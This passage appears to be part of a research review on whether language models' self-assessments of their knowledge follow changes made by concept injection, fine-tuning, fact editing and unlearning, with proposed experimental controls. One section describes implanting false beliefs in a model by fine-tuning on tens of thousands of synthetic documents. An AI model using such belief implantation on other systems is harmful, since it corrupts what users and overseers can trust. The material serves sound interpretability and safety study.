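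Hahami and colleagues then repeated the injections while asking factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The log-odds of "yes" rose by 3.22. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the changes on the detection question and the factual questions had a correlation of 0.999. The model's apparent success at detection was entirely due to a shift toward "yes" that affected unrelated questions just as much.

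*Introspection or entropy?*, an online post, reports a similar comparison for 14 open models. On average, injection shifted answers to the detection question no more than answers to factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?", although it shifted them much more in some models and much less in others. The size of the shift depended mainly on the model's answer before injection. Confident "no" answers moved towards "yes", and in several models confident "yes" answers also moved towards "no". Injection seems to have made these models less sure of their answers in general.

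Other results are more mixed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from zero to a peak of 12–16% on the absurd question of whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. But Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions when researchers injected concepts into Claude Opus 4.1. That control counted the model's answers, which can hide a large change in the log-odds of "yes". If the log-odds rise from −8 to −4, the model still almost always says "no".

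The choice of comparison questions matters for the same reason. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2% on questions with an obvious answer, but by up to 25.8% on questions the model often gets wrong, so using only obvious questions would have made the general effect look negligible.

A uniform increase in log-odds can look like tracking when the taught and comparison questions start with different scores. If training raises the log-odds of every question by 1, taught questions that start at 0.50 rise to 0.73, while comparison questions that start at 0.05 rise only to 0.13. Subtracting the comparison group's increase from the taught group's leaves a difference of about 0.16. The two groups therefore need similar starting scores, and it helps to repeat the analysis in log-odds.

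Another option is a task in which a general preference for "yes" can't help. Hahami and colleagues asked their model which of ten sentences had received an injection, and it was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This result is much better evidence that the model is sensitive to the injection than its answers to their yes-or-no question. A self-assessment experiment could similarly show the model both questions in a pair and ask which one it can answer, presenting each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position.

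### Training that makes a question familiar

Teaching a model the answer to a question also exposes it to the names in that question. During training, the model may have seen the name "Grete Stern" dozens of times, and it might now give a higher score to any question containing that name. People make a similar mistake when they think they know an answer because the subject is familiar. With only taught and untouched questions, researchers cannot tell whether the score follows knowledge or exposure, because the model has been exposed to exactly the questions it has learned to answer.

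Singh and colleagues found the same flaw in experiments on concept injection. If every trial has either an injection or nothing unusual, a model can succeed by detecting anything unusual. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection on these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt.

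For self-assessment, the equivalent is a placebo change, which exposes the model to the question's wording or subject without supplying the answer. The training should have the same length and number of repetitions as the real teaching. There are several ways to write it, and they test different things:

| Group | Example of training text | Model has seen the subject | Model has an answer to give | Answer is right |
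|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. | yes | yes | yes |
| Placebo, other fact | Grete Stern worked as a photographer in Buenos Aires. | yes | no | no |
| Placebo, false answer | Grete Stern was married to Erik Lund. | yes | yes | no |
| Untouched | none | no | no | no |

(The table treats the model as having no answer unless training supplies one. In reality it will usually guess something.)

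If the score rises as much after the sentence about Buenos Aires as after the sentence about Coppola, exposure to the subject is enough to explain the rise. The false answer is a much stricter comparison, because a model that has learned "Erik Lund" has no obvious way to detect that the name is wrong unless it conflicts with something else the model has learned. Equal rises for the true and false answers would mean that the score depends on whether the model has an answer ready, regardless of whether it is true. That score would still depend on the state of the model, so this result would not support the question-only explanation.

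A placebo can also improve a model's accuracy without containing the right answers. Fu and colleagues put short texts before 1,460 trivia questions, after removing any text that contained the right answer. Words related to the question still raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 40.8% to 47.8%, presumably by helping it recall answers. Related sentences with false content raised its average self-assessment from 0.60 to 0.77, while its accuracy fell slightly. Fu and colleagues put these texts in the prompt and had already trained the model's self-assessment, so placebo training could have a different effect. But the results are a good reason to measure correctness in the placebo group, and they make familiarity a serious alternative explanation for higher self-assessment.

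Paraphrasing the test question helps rule out familiar wording as the reason a model predicts it will answer correctly. If the training text is a plain statement, the test can ask "Who was Grete Stern's husband?", a phrasing that never appeared in training. The question still contains her name, which is also familiar, so paraphrases can't replace a placebo. The researcher also has to check that the model answers the paraphrase correctly, because some edits work only for the original wording.

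In an invented example, a researcher randomly assigns matched questions to three groups, each with a mean self-assessment of 0.40. The placebo uses other facts about the same subjects.

| Group | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Placebo | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Untouched | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The rise of 0.20 on untouched questions is general drift. The rise on placebo questions was 0.10 larger, which is the effect of familiarity. The rise on taught questions was 0.05 larger again, and only this part is specific to knowledge. The total rise on taught questions was 0.35, so looking at them alone would have overestimated the effect of knowledge by a factor of seven.

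The split assumes that the effects are additive. In log-odds, the three parts are 0.81, 0.44 and 0.25, which have the same order and similar proportions. But familiarity might have a different effect when the model also has an answer, so 0.05 is strictly the effect of supplying the answer to a model already familiar with the subject.

The size of the effect also matters. If the teaching raised the success rate on taught questions from 0 to 90%, and the model still got all the others wrong, calibrated self-assessments would average 0.90 higher for the taught group than for the placebo group. A difference of 0.05 could be statistically reliable in a large experiment but almost useless for deciding which answers to trust. The untouched questions would also have an average score of 0.60 despite a success rate of zero.

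### Training the self-assessment itself

If the update includes examples in which the model says it can answer the taught questions, the model could memorise "yes" for each of them, and the score would rise even if the model had failed to learn the facts. The simplest solution is to train on text that contains the facts and nothing about whether the model knows them. If the score comes from a probe or a value head, the researcher must not retrain that component after the update.

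Training a model to assess itself before the experiment doesn't necessarily spoil the test. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) came from a trained head, and such a head would be a fair subject if its training had ended before the knowledge change and used other questions. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that a trained self-assessment doesn't always remain tied to the old model. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its response would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed. The training labels described the model's original behaviour, but its behaviour shifted somewhat during training.

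Where the original labels and the new behaviour disagreed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on three sets of tasks. This happened only when the training also penalised large changes in behaviour; without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better. A trained self-report can therefore follow later changes, but does not always do so.

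A model's self-assessments can also be accurate on an unaltered model without following what it knows. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained language models to report the activation of a single neuron. The reports correlated well with the true values on ordinary text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value with a random one during the run, reports for neurons in late layers were mostly no better than chance, so the models must have been using other signals that usually accompany the neuron's activity. Tang and colleagues count a report as faithful only if it succeeds in both settings. By the same standard, a self-assessment should predict correctness before the weights are changed and also change when the weights do.

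### Two effects of the same change

Even a well-controlled rise in the score may not depend on the stored answer. The update could store the answer in one part of the network and separately raise the score for questions about Grete Stern's marriage. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, call this causal bypassing. In their example, training a model to seek risks may also give it the stored belief that it is risk-seeking. It would then still describe itself as risk-seeking even if it stopped seeking risks.

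A placebo can detect a bypass that exposure alone can create, but not one that forms only when the training text supplies an answer. To test for the second kind, a researcher could teach the model the fact and then remove it with a narrow edit. If the model can no longer answer but its score stays high, the score did not depend on the answer. Subtracting a low-rank adapter would not work for this test because it restores the original weights, removing both the fact and the bypass.

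It is hard to tell in advance which interventions avoid this problem. Morris and Plunkett initially thought that concept injection did, at least when the model is asked whether an injection has occurred. They saw no way for a vector representing capital letters to make a model report an injection except through the altered internal state. But the vector could also do so by making the model more likely to answer "yes" in general, and they later added a note that the experiment might not avoid the problem.

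Changes that make a model lose correct answers can also help separate the effects of familiarity and correctness on the score. Learning a fact increases both the model's exposure to the subject and its correctness, whereas an edit that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris increases exposure but reduces correctness, so the two should push the score in opposite directions. If the score doesn't fall, though, the result is hard to interpret, because the edited model has a new answer and may have no sign that it is wrong. Removing the answer without replacing it is a fairer test. But unlearning often leaves a plausible wrong answer behind, as with the pay rise for NHS Scotland staff, so researchers need to report these cases separately from those in which the model has no consistent answer.

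Testing on losses of knowledge also exposes confidence that rises during training regardless of the question, which testing on gains alone would hide. Wang and colleagues tested a baseline that ignored the questions and gave later checkpoints more confidence than earlier ones. Because models usually improve during training, the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.78 on the TriviaQA contrast sets for Marin 8B, an open model. They therefore also used a measure that gives gains and losses equal weight, however many there are of each. The baseline scored zero on that measure because it was right about every gain and wrong about every loss.

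Their experiment differs importantly from a test of P(IK) because it measured confidence in answers the model had already given. The answer itself could therefore provide a clue that isn't available when a model assesses itself from the question alone. An early checkpoint scored later checkpoints' answers without access to their weights, using its own probability for each answer, and reached an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70 on the TriviaQA contrast sets.

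### Why AUROC can fall while scores track knowledge

Researchers often compare AUROC before and after an update. Fu and colleagues, for example, found that it fell in six of seven models after fine-tuning on new facts. But AUROC can fall even when the scores have responded to the new knowledge, just as it can rise when no score has changed.

In an invented example, a model knows the answers to questions A and B but not to C and D. It gives A and B scores of 0.8 and 0.7, and C and D scores of 0.3 and 0.2, so its AUROC is 1. It then learns the answer to D.

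| Question | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, known throughout | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B, known throughout | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| C, unknown throughout | 0.30 | 0.65 | +0.35 |
| D, learned | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 |

After the update, the model gets three answers right and one wrong, which gives three pairs of a right and a wrong answer. A and B score higher than C, but D scores lower, so the AUROC is 2/3, or 0.67. Yet the score of the learned question rose by 0.05 more than that of the question that stayed unknown. With only four questions this could be chance, but the same pattern over several hundred random pairs of questions would be evidence that the scores follow changes in what the model knows.

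Now suppose the model had learned C instead, and its predictions had risen to 0.60 for C and 0.65 for D. The AUROC would again fall from 1 to 0.67, but the prediction would have risen by 0.30 for C, which the model had learned, and by 0.45 for D, which it still didn't know. The two cases have the same AUROC before and after, so we can distinguish them only by the changes in predictions on individual questions.

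Calibration can also mislead if the analysis covers only questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and the other doesn't. Wang and colleagues give the example of two checkpoints that each have an independent 80% chance of answering any question correctly, so the ideal confidence is always 0.8. Only the earlier checkpoint is right on 16% of the questions, and only the later one is right on another 16%. Each checkpoint is therefore right on half of the questions in the analysis, which makes a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.8 look overconfident.

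They correct for this by converting the two confidences, $p_1$ and $p_2$, into the chance that the first checkpoint is the one that is right:

$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)}.$$

When both confidences are 0.8, the formula gives 0.5, as it should. It assumes that when exactly one checkpoint is right, the odds of it being the first rather than the second are the same as if the checkpoints were independent. Counting how often the right answer has the higher confidence avoids this assumption.

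### What a decisive test would need

A test that met all these objections would satisfy the following conditions:

1. The researcher matches questions on topic, form, rarity and starting score, assigns them at random to be taught, given a placebo or left alone, and keeps all of them in the main analysis.
2. The prompts, grader and method of obtaining the score stay the same. The update contains no examples of self-assessment, and nobody retrains the probe or head afterwards.
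3. The researcher measures correctness in every group before and after the change, using several sampled answers and paraphrased questions.
4. The placebo involves as much training as the real change and leaves correctness where it was.
5. The experiment includes gains and losses of knowledge, with separate results for each. Some of the losses involve facts that the model learned earlier in the experiment.
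6. The main result is the difference in score changes between the changed and placebo questions, in probabilities and in log-odds. The researcher reports its uncertainty and compares its size with the change in correctness.

If scores rose when the model gained knowledge and fell when it lost knowledge, by more than in the placebo group, they could not be a fixed function of the question's text. This result would also exclude a new rule based on topic, format or apparent difficulty, a general shift towards "yes", and the kinds of familiarity that the placebo reproduced. If scores fell after a recently taught fact was removed, they could not have been responding only to a permanent trace of the teaching.

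The remaining explanations all involve something in the model that changes along with its knowledge, which could be the fact itself or a cue such as how strongly one answer stands out from the alternatives. Passing the test would not establish introspection in Singh and colleagues' strong sense, which requires the model to represent its own internal states as such. Their example is a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a threshold. The rule could be very accurate, and its output would depend on the model's internal state, but it would involve no such representation.

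## Teaching new facts by fine-tuning

The simplest way to change what a model knows is to fine-tune it on questions and their answers. Fu and colleagues did this with six Qwen2.5 models and LLaMA-3.1-8B, then asked each model again whether it could answer trivia questions correctly. The training examples contained no self-assessments, so any change in how often a model answered "yes" was a side effect of learning answers. This makes the experiment the most direct test so far of whether self-assessment follows knowledge.

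All seven models answered more questions correctly after training, but AUROC fell in six of them.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Illusion rate | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 → 0.503 | 28% → 1% | 85% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 → 0.494 | 56% → 62% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 → 0.519 | 8% → 18% | 68% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 → 0.682 | 51% → 36% | 20% → 39% |
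| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 → 0.766 | 50% → 59% | 19% → 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 → 0.793 | 62% → 73% | 8% → 8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 → 0.634 | 81% → 70% | 16% → 25% |

The result is less uniform than "six of seven" makes it sound. The 0.5B and 1.5B models started with AUROCs close to 0.5, so their self-assessments had almost no accuracy to lose. Fu and colleagues don't say how many questions this comparison used, or whether the models had seen them in training. With 1,000 questions, the size of their usual test set, the sampling error of an AUROC would be about 0.02, and most of the other changes are not much larger. The exception is Qwen2.5-3B, whose AUROC fell by 0.220. After training, its self-assessment was "yes" for 18% of the questions it got wrong and only 14% of those it got right.

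The models' errors also changed in different directions. The 14B and 32B models became more prone to illusions, with no increase in omissions. The 0.5B and 7B models and LLaMA instead failed more often to recognise questions they could answer. Qwen2.5-3B made both kinds of error more often. Size doesn't fully explain these differences, since the 1.5B model changed in the same direction as the two largest.

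Accuracy rose in every model, so the share of "yes" answers should have risen too if self-assessment tracked accuracy. The rates in the table imply that it rose in only three models. In the 14B model, it rose from about 70% to 78%, roughly in line with accuracy, but in the 7B model, it fell from 66% to 51% while accuracy rose by 7 percentage points.

A separate set of runs with stricter grading gave similar results for most model sizes. AUROC fell from 0.724 to 0.519 in the 3B model and rose slightly in the 14B model. But it fell from 0.735 to 0.592 in the 7B model, a much larger drop than in the table, so the size of the effect in a given model depends heavily on training details.

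### Damage to facts the model already knew

These results are hard to interpret mainly because fine-tuning does more than add the facts in the training data. In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and tested it on 1,000 others. Accuracy rose from 0.680 to 0.874 on the taught questions but fell from 0.672 to 0.546 on the held-out ones. For at least one in eight of the held-out questions, the model had forgotten, or could no longer retrieve, a correct answer it would otherwise have given.

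AUROC on the held-out questions fell from 0.688 to 0.519, and the model now predicted that it could answer almost all of them. Its self-assessment may have failed to keep up with new knowledge. It is equally possible that training disrupted both recall and self-assessment, in which case we could learn little from the result about how the two are normally connected.

Accuracy also fell outside TriviaQA, from 0.376 to 0.191 on Natural Questions (a set of questions people had typed into Google) and from 0.527 to 0.224 on WebQuestions, another factual dataset. In a related run, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 80% to 37%. But scores on two multiple-choice exams rose slightly, so a researcher who used only such exams would have missed these losses.

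Forgetting of this kind was already familiar. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, had measured it in PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked the model each question 170 times, using ten different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if it never gave the right answer. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to reproduce known ones, and as it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

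$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned to answer. If half the examples are known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned everything should score about 36.4%. Stopping training early therefore avoided most of the harm, but largely because the model did not learn the new facts.

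Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a habit of giving answers that had no basis in its existing knowledge. The harm extended to types of question absent from training, which supports their explanation. If they were right, self-assessment might well suffer too, because the same habit could make the model answer "yes" whenever it is asked if its answers are correct.

Later experiments point to a different cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the forgetting in newer open models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on known facts left out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed high. They then taught the model which countries invented places belong to, giving some places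 names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others random identifiers. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the invented names were realistic, and by 0 to 4 points when they were random identifiers. Both kinds of training reward answers with no basis in earlier knowledge, so a general habit of guessing can't explain the difference.

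Their explanation treats the model's stored facts as a lookup table, much as ROME does. Each subject has a key vector $k$ and each possible answer $y$ has an output vector $u_y$. One training step on a new subject with answer $a$ changes the score that an old subject gives to $y$ by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u\rangle \,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar u$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, by an amount that depends on the similarity of the two keys. Facts the model held with only a small margin over the next-best answer are the first to go.

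A comparison question about another photographer of Grete Stern's generation is a good match for the one about her husband, but that similarity also makes it more prone to interference. Self-distillation can reduce this problem by adding a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model. Kaplan and colleagues used it to cut the forgetting from about 15 percentage points to 2, with almost no loss of new facts. They did not test self-assessment, but their method would change the model's knowledge much more cleanly than ordinary fine-tuning.

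Researchers still disagree about what changes inside the model. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that learning new facts weakened a model's attention to the name in a question, and that adding a few known facts late in training largely restored it. Other researchers found that attention stayed stable in a much smaller model that was forgetting just as badly. In either case, forgetting could also explain a drop in self-assessment after ordinary fine-tuning.

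### Training only the answer

Fu and colleagues also tried a gentler form of training. The model first writes its own responses to each question, 32 of them in the main experiment. If a response names Charlotte Brontë as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, the researchers replace her name with "Jane Austen" and leave the rest unchanged. Training then adjusts the weights to make only those two words more probable, using the surrounding text as context but leaving it out of the loss. The researchers also used a learning rate one-fifth as high as in ordinary fine-tuning, so the methods differed in more than the span of text trained on.

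The method taught the facts better than ordinary fine-tuning without changing held-out accuracy, but AUROC still fell on both sets of questions. The last row of this table follows from the rows above it.

| | Taught, before | Taught, after | Held-out, before | Held-out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.0% | 96.6% | 67.2% | 67.9% |
| AUROC | 0.702 | 0.575 | 0.688 | 0.603 |
| "Yes" when it answers correctly | 89.1% | 68.1% | 87.8% | 71.7% |
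| "Yes" when it answers wrongly | 65.3% | 58.9% | 68.3% | 60.1% |
| "Yes" overall | 81.5% | 67.8% | 81.4% | 68.0% |

The held-out columns rule out large-scale forgetting as the reason for the fall. They also fit poorly with the idea, central to Fu and colleagues' account, that self-assessment keeps describing the old model. Accuracy on these questions, which were not used in training, barely changed. Unless many gains and losses cancelled out, the model's correctness on most of them was the same before and after training, so a self-assessment that still described the old model would have kept an AUROC close to 0.688. Instead, the scores changed and became less accurate.

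Comparing the new scores with the old model's correctness could show whether self-assessment is out of date or damaged. It would be out of date if the scores still predicted the old model's correctness well, and damaged if they predicted neither the old model's correctness nor the new model's. Fu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Other signals of confidence got worse at the same time, which also suggests general damage. On the held-out questions, the AUROC of the probability the model gave to its own answer fell from 0.730 before training to 0.571 after the gentler training, a larger drop than in self-assessment. In the related run on school mathematics problems, the same method of replacing only the wrong answers still reduced accuracy from 80% to 65%.

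Fine-tuning can make confidence measures less reliable even when it is not meant to teach facts. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined measures based on token probabilities or agreement between repeated outputs, in models trained for translation, reading comprehension and mathematics. The measures became worse at ranking outputs by quality in 112 of 216 combinations of model, task and measure, and better in the other 104. They depended partly on how closely an output resembled the training data. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. In one setting, ordinary fine-tuning worsened the Brier score of that confidence by 14.7 points, and a gentler method worsened it by 9.1.

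Experiments by Fu and colleagues suggest where in the network the disturbance might arise. They scrambled the name in a question, then restored the model's original activations one layer at a time to see which layers brought back its original "yes" or "no". The effect peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network, later than the layers that earlier work had linked to recalling facts. Training on answers mostly changed the early and middle layers, while training on self-assessments mostly changed the late ones. Self-assessment can still follow knowledge despite this separation, because late layers receive their input from earlier ones. But a late layer trained on the old model's activations may not work properly on the new ones, just as a probe may fail if it isn't retrained after the model changes.

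### Runs that disagree

In the main experiment, the held-out AUROC after ordinary fine-tuning was 0.519, close to guessing. Fu and colleagues then repeated this training three times with different random seeds and got 0.635, 0.627 and 0.619. The average of these, 0.627, is 0.061 below the original 0.688, compared with a fall of 0.169 in the main experiment.

The repeats used a batch size of 8 per processor, while the main run used 1. With the same number of passes through the data, a larger batch means fewer weight updates, which could explain the gap. Held-out accuracy fell slightly further in the repeats, to 0.521, even though they did less harm to self-assessment, so milder forgetting doesn't explain the difference.

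The repeats also weaken the evidence for the gentler method. Fu and colleagues compare its AUROC of 0.603 with 0.519 and conclude that it disturbs self-assessment only mildly. Compared with the 0.627 from the repeats, it has no advantage in AUROC, although it does protect accuracy. They report only one run of the gentler training by itself, and the difference between 0.603 and 0.627 is within the error expected from 1,000 questions. It is reasonable to conclude that AUROC usually falls, by roughly 0.06 to 0.17 in this model, and that preserving accuracy is not enough to prevent this.

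### The missing comparison, question by question

Fu and colleagues report only totals for each set, not how the score changed on each question. AUROC can fall even when scores follow knowledge, as in the invented four-question example, so these results can't establish that self-assessment didn't follow the new facts. The same limitation applies to their test of direct editing with MEMIT.

The totals do allow a rough check, because the taught and held-out questions come from the same dataset and started with almost the same accuracy and share of "yes". After the gentler training, accuracy had risen by 28.6 percentage points on the taught questions and 0.7 on the held-out ones. If the model's self-assessments were calibrated, the share of "yes" would have risen by about 28 points more on the taught questions than on the held-out ones, but it fell by 13.7 and 13.4 points respectively.

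Weaker tracking is harder to exclude. Even on held-out questions, the model said "yes" to 72% of those it got right and 60% of those it got wrong, so correctness made only a modest difference to begin with. Suppose it treated newly learned questions exactly like questions it still got wrong. Among all the taught questions it now answered correctly, about 30% were newly learned, and the expected share of "yes" would be

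$$0.704 \times 71.7\% + 0.296 \times 60.1\% \approx 68.3\%.$$

If the model treated newly learned questions like those it had known all along, the share would be 71.7%. It was 68.1%, almost exactly the figure expected if learning the answers had made no difference. But 68.1% is less than two standard errors below 71.7%, so the result is suggestive at best. The calculation also assumes that training affected previously known questions equally in both sets. And it counts only answers of "yes" and "no", so it would miss a rise in score from 0.20 to 0.45.

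Fu and colleagues must have had the data to settle this, because computing AUROC requires a score and a grade for every question. Reporting the average change in score separately for questions the model learned, forgot, knew throughout and never knew would be far more informative than another AUROC. Ordinary fine-tuning would be useful despite the damage it does, since it produces hundreds of gains and losses in one run. The losses would need careful interpretation, because the facts a model forgets are probably those it held weakly, and their scores may have been low from the start.

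Fu and colleagues restored AUROC by retraining the model's self-assessment after the update. The updated model therefore still contained information that could predict its correctness, but its existing self-assessment used that information poorly.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used fictional facts, which a model can't have seen in earlier training. They taught the model these facts, then trained it to assess itself on ordinary trivia, and found that its self-assessments of the fictional facts improved. Because the self-assessment training came last, the result shows that this skill can extend to recently learned facts, but not that an existing self-assessment follows later changes in knowledge. The teaching also makes the fictional subjects familiar, so the design still needs a placebo to control for this familiarity.

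### Confidence about people absent from training

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports that as small models learned facts about some people, they also became more confident about people they had never encountered. The researchers trained the models from scratch on invented biographies, typically of 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes such as birthplace, university and employer. They tracked the probabilities that the models gave to these attributes, both for people in the data and for 16,000 others whose biographies the models never saw.

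Learning went through three phases. The model first learned how common each university or city was. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the best level possible without knowing anything about individuals. Finally, it began to connect names with attributes. As soon as it started getting known people right, it also started making confident but wrong predictions about unknown people.

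The measurement depends on a property of the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Suppose there are ten equally common universities. A model that knows nothing about a person should give each a probability of 0.1, for a loss of $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$. If it instead gives one university 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, and its favourite is right only one time in ten, its average loss is

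$$0.1 \times (-\ln 0.91) + 0.9 \times (-\ln 0.01) \approx 4.2.$$

A loss above the guesser's level on unknown people therefore indicates overconfidence, and that is what Zucchet and colleagues found.

The lookup-table picture suggests why the two appear together. The model can use its stored facts only if its answer depends on the name it is given. An unfamiliar name still produces a key that partly matches the keys of familiar people, so the table returns something. This gives the model a source of false confidence that it didn't have before it learned to look up names.

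These are probabilities of answers, and the researchers never asked the models to assess their own correctness. But if self-assessment depends partly on how strongly one answer stands out, teaching a model facts about some photographers could also raise its self-assessment scores for others. That would hide tracking in a comparison of averages and could look like a general shift towards "yes". Self-assessments could still separate the two groups at least partly, because the models remained more confident about people they had seen than about strangers.

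When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on new people, the model first had to unlearn these confident wrong predictions. Its accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing some of the original biographies into the training data helped accuracy recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in the original data didn't cause this collapse, and it raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%. An experiment on self-assessment could therefore use half-known facts to increase correctness with much less damage to existing knowledge. If it taught entirely new facts, its results would depend on when training stopped, because the model mostly loses knowledge in the first few hundred steps and gains some after much longer training.

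## Editing and removing single facts

A false edit, such as the one that moves the Space Needle to Paris, replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so a self-assessment score that follows correctness should fall. But the model may produce the new answer as readily as the old one, and if the score depends only on how strongly the model favours an answer, it will stay high.

A true edit can't separate these two possibilities. When a model learns that Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola, its answer becomes both right and definite, so the score should rise either way. A false edit isn't enough by itself either. A high score afterwards could reflect the strength of the answer or just the wording of the question, while a low score could come from general damage of the kind that fine-tuning caused. An experiment that makes both kinds of edit, with the same editor and matched questions, gives each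 explanation a different pattern:

| Self-assessment follows | True edit (wrong to right) | False edit (right to wrong) | False edit (wrong to another wrong answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the question's text | no change | no change | no change |
| exposure to the subject | rises | rises | rises |
| strength of the answer | rises | little change | rises |
| correctness | rises | falls | stays low |

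After a false edit, the score can fall only if something left in the weights conflicts with "Paris", such as an association between the tower and the 1962 Seattle World's Fair. If the edit leaves no such conflict, a score that stays high is inaccurate, but no self-assessment based on the model's internal state could do better.

Experiments on editing often insert only false facts. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a widely used test set, from false statements because earlier tests often inserted answers that the model was already likely to give, which made editing look easier than it is. False statements start with low probabilities, so they test the editing method properly. But a test of self-assessment also needs edits that insert true facts.

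### Implanted false beliefs

In *Believe It or Not*, the most thorough study of false facts in a model's weights, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, describing a world in which it was true, and fine-tuned the model on these along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this method with a persuasive system prompt and with AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME that restricts each edit to directions meant to leave other facts unchanged.

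In one test, the models were told that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Models trained on the documents gave the false answer only slightly less often than before the warning. Models that had received the false claim in a system prompt often went back to giving the true answer, and the AlphaEdit models did badly throughout. Training on the documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the error in a text stating the law, it identified the law as false.

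These tests measure whether a model keeps giving an answer under pressure, but not how likely the model thinks the answer is to be right. No published study seems to have measured that for implanted false beliefs. If the implanted fact were plausible, the model would probably still rate its answer as likely to be right, because even an explicit warning barely changed the answers in these tests. If the fact were absurd, the rating might be lower, and the gravity example suggests that it could depend on how the researcher phrases the request.

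Slocum and colleagues also report how often the model declined to answer, which comes close to a self-assessment. Some of their facts concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as the false claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. The original model declined to answer 50% of the questions about such events, on the grounds that the events were too recent. After training on the false documents, it declined only 20%. The model answered more often even though its new answers were false, which fits the view that its decision to answer depends more on the strength of the answer than on its truth. But exposure to the subject could have had the same effect, and nobody trained a comparison model on true accounts of the same events.

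Fine-tuning a model separately for each fact makes a large experiment expensive. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a possible shortcut, which is to train a model once to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as if it had learned it in training. These models came close to models with individually implanted facts on some tests and fell short on others. A researcher could then swap a true statement in the prompt for a false one and ask for a self-assessment with each. However, the weights would stay the same, so the result would show how self-assessment responds to the prompt rather than to a change in knowledge.

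### One batch of 200 edits

Fu and colleagues asked an edited model to assess itself. They used MEMIT to simultaneously edit 200 facts from zsRE, a set of questions about relations between people, places and things. They measured the model's accuracy and self-assessment on those facts and on 1,000 TriviaQA questions that the edit did not target.

| | Edited facts, before | Edited facts, after | Other questions, before | Other questions, after |
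|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.035 | 0.640 | 0.633 | 0.627 |
| AUROC | 0.594 | 0.553 | 0.726 | 0.709 |

Editing changed the model's knowledge much more cleanly than ordinary fine-tuning did. The model gained about 120 correct answers on the edited facts, and its accuracy on the other questions fell by less than one percentage point. Fu and colleagues conclude that a model's self-assessment can stop matching its knowledge even when that knowledge changes without gradient training.

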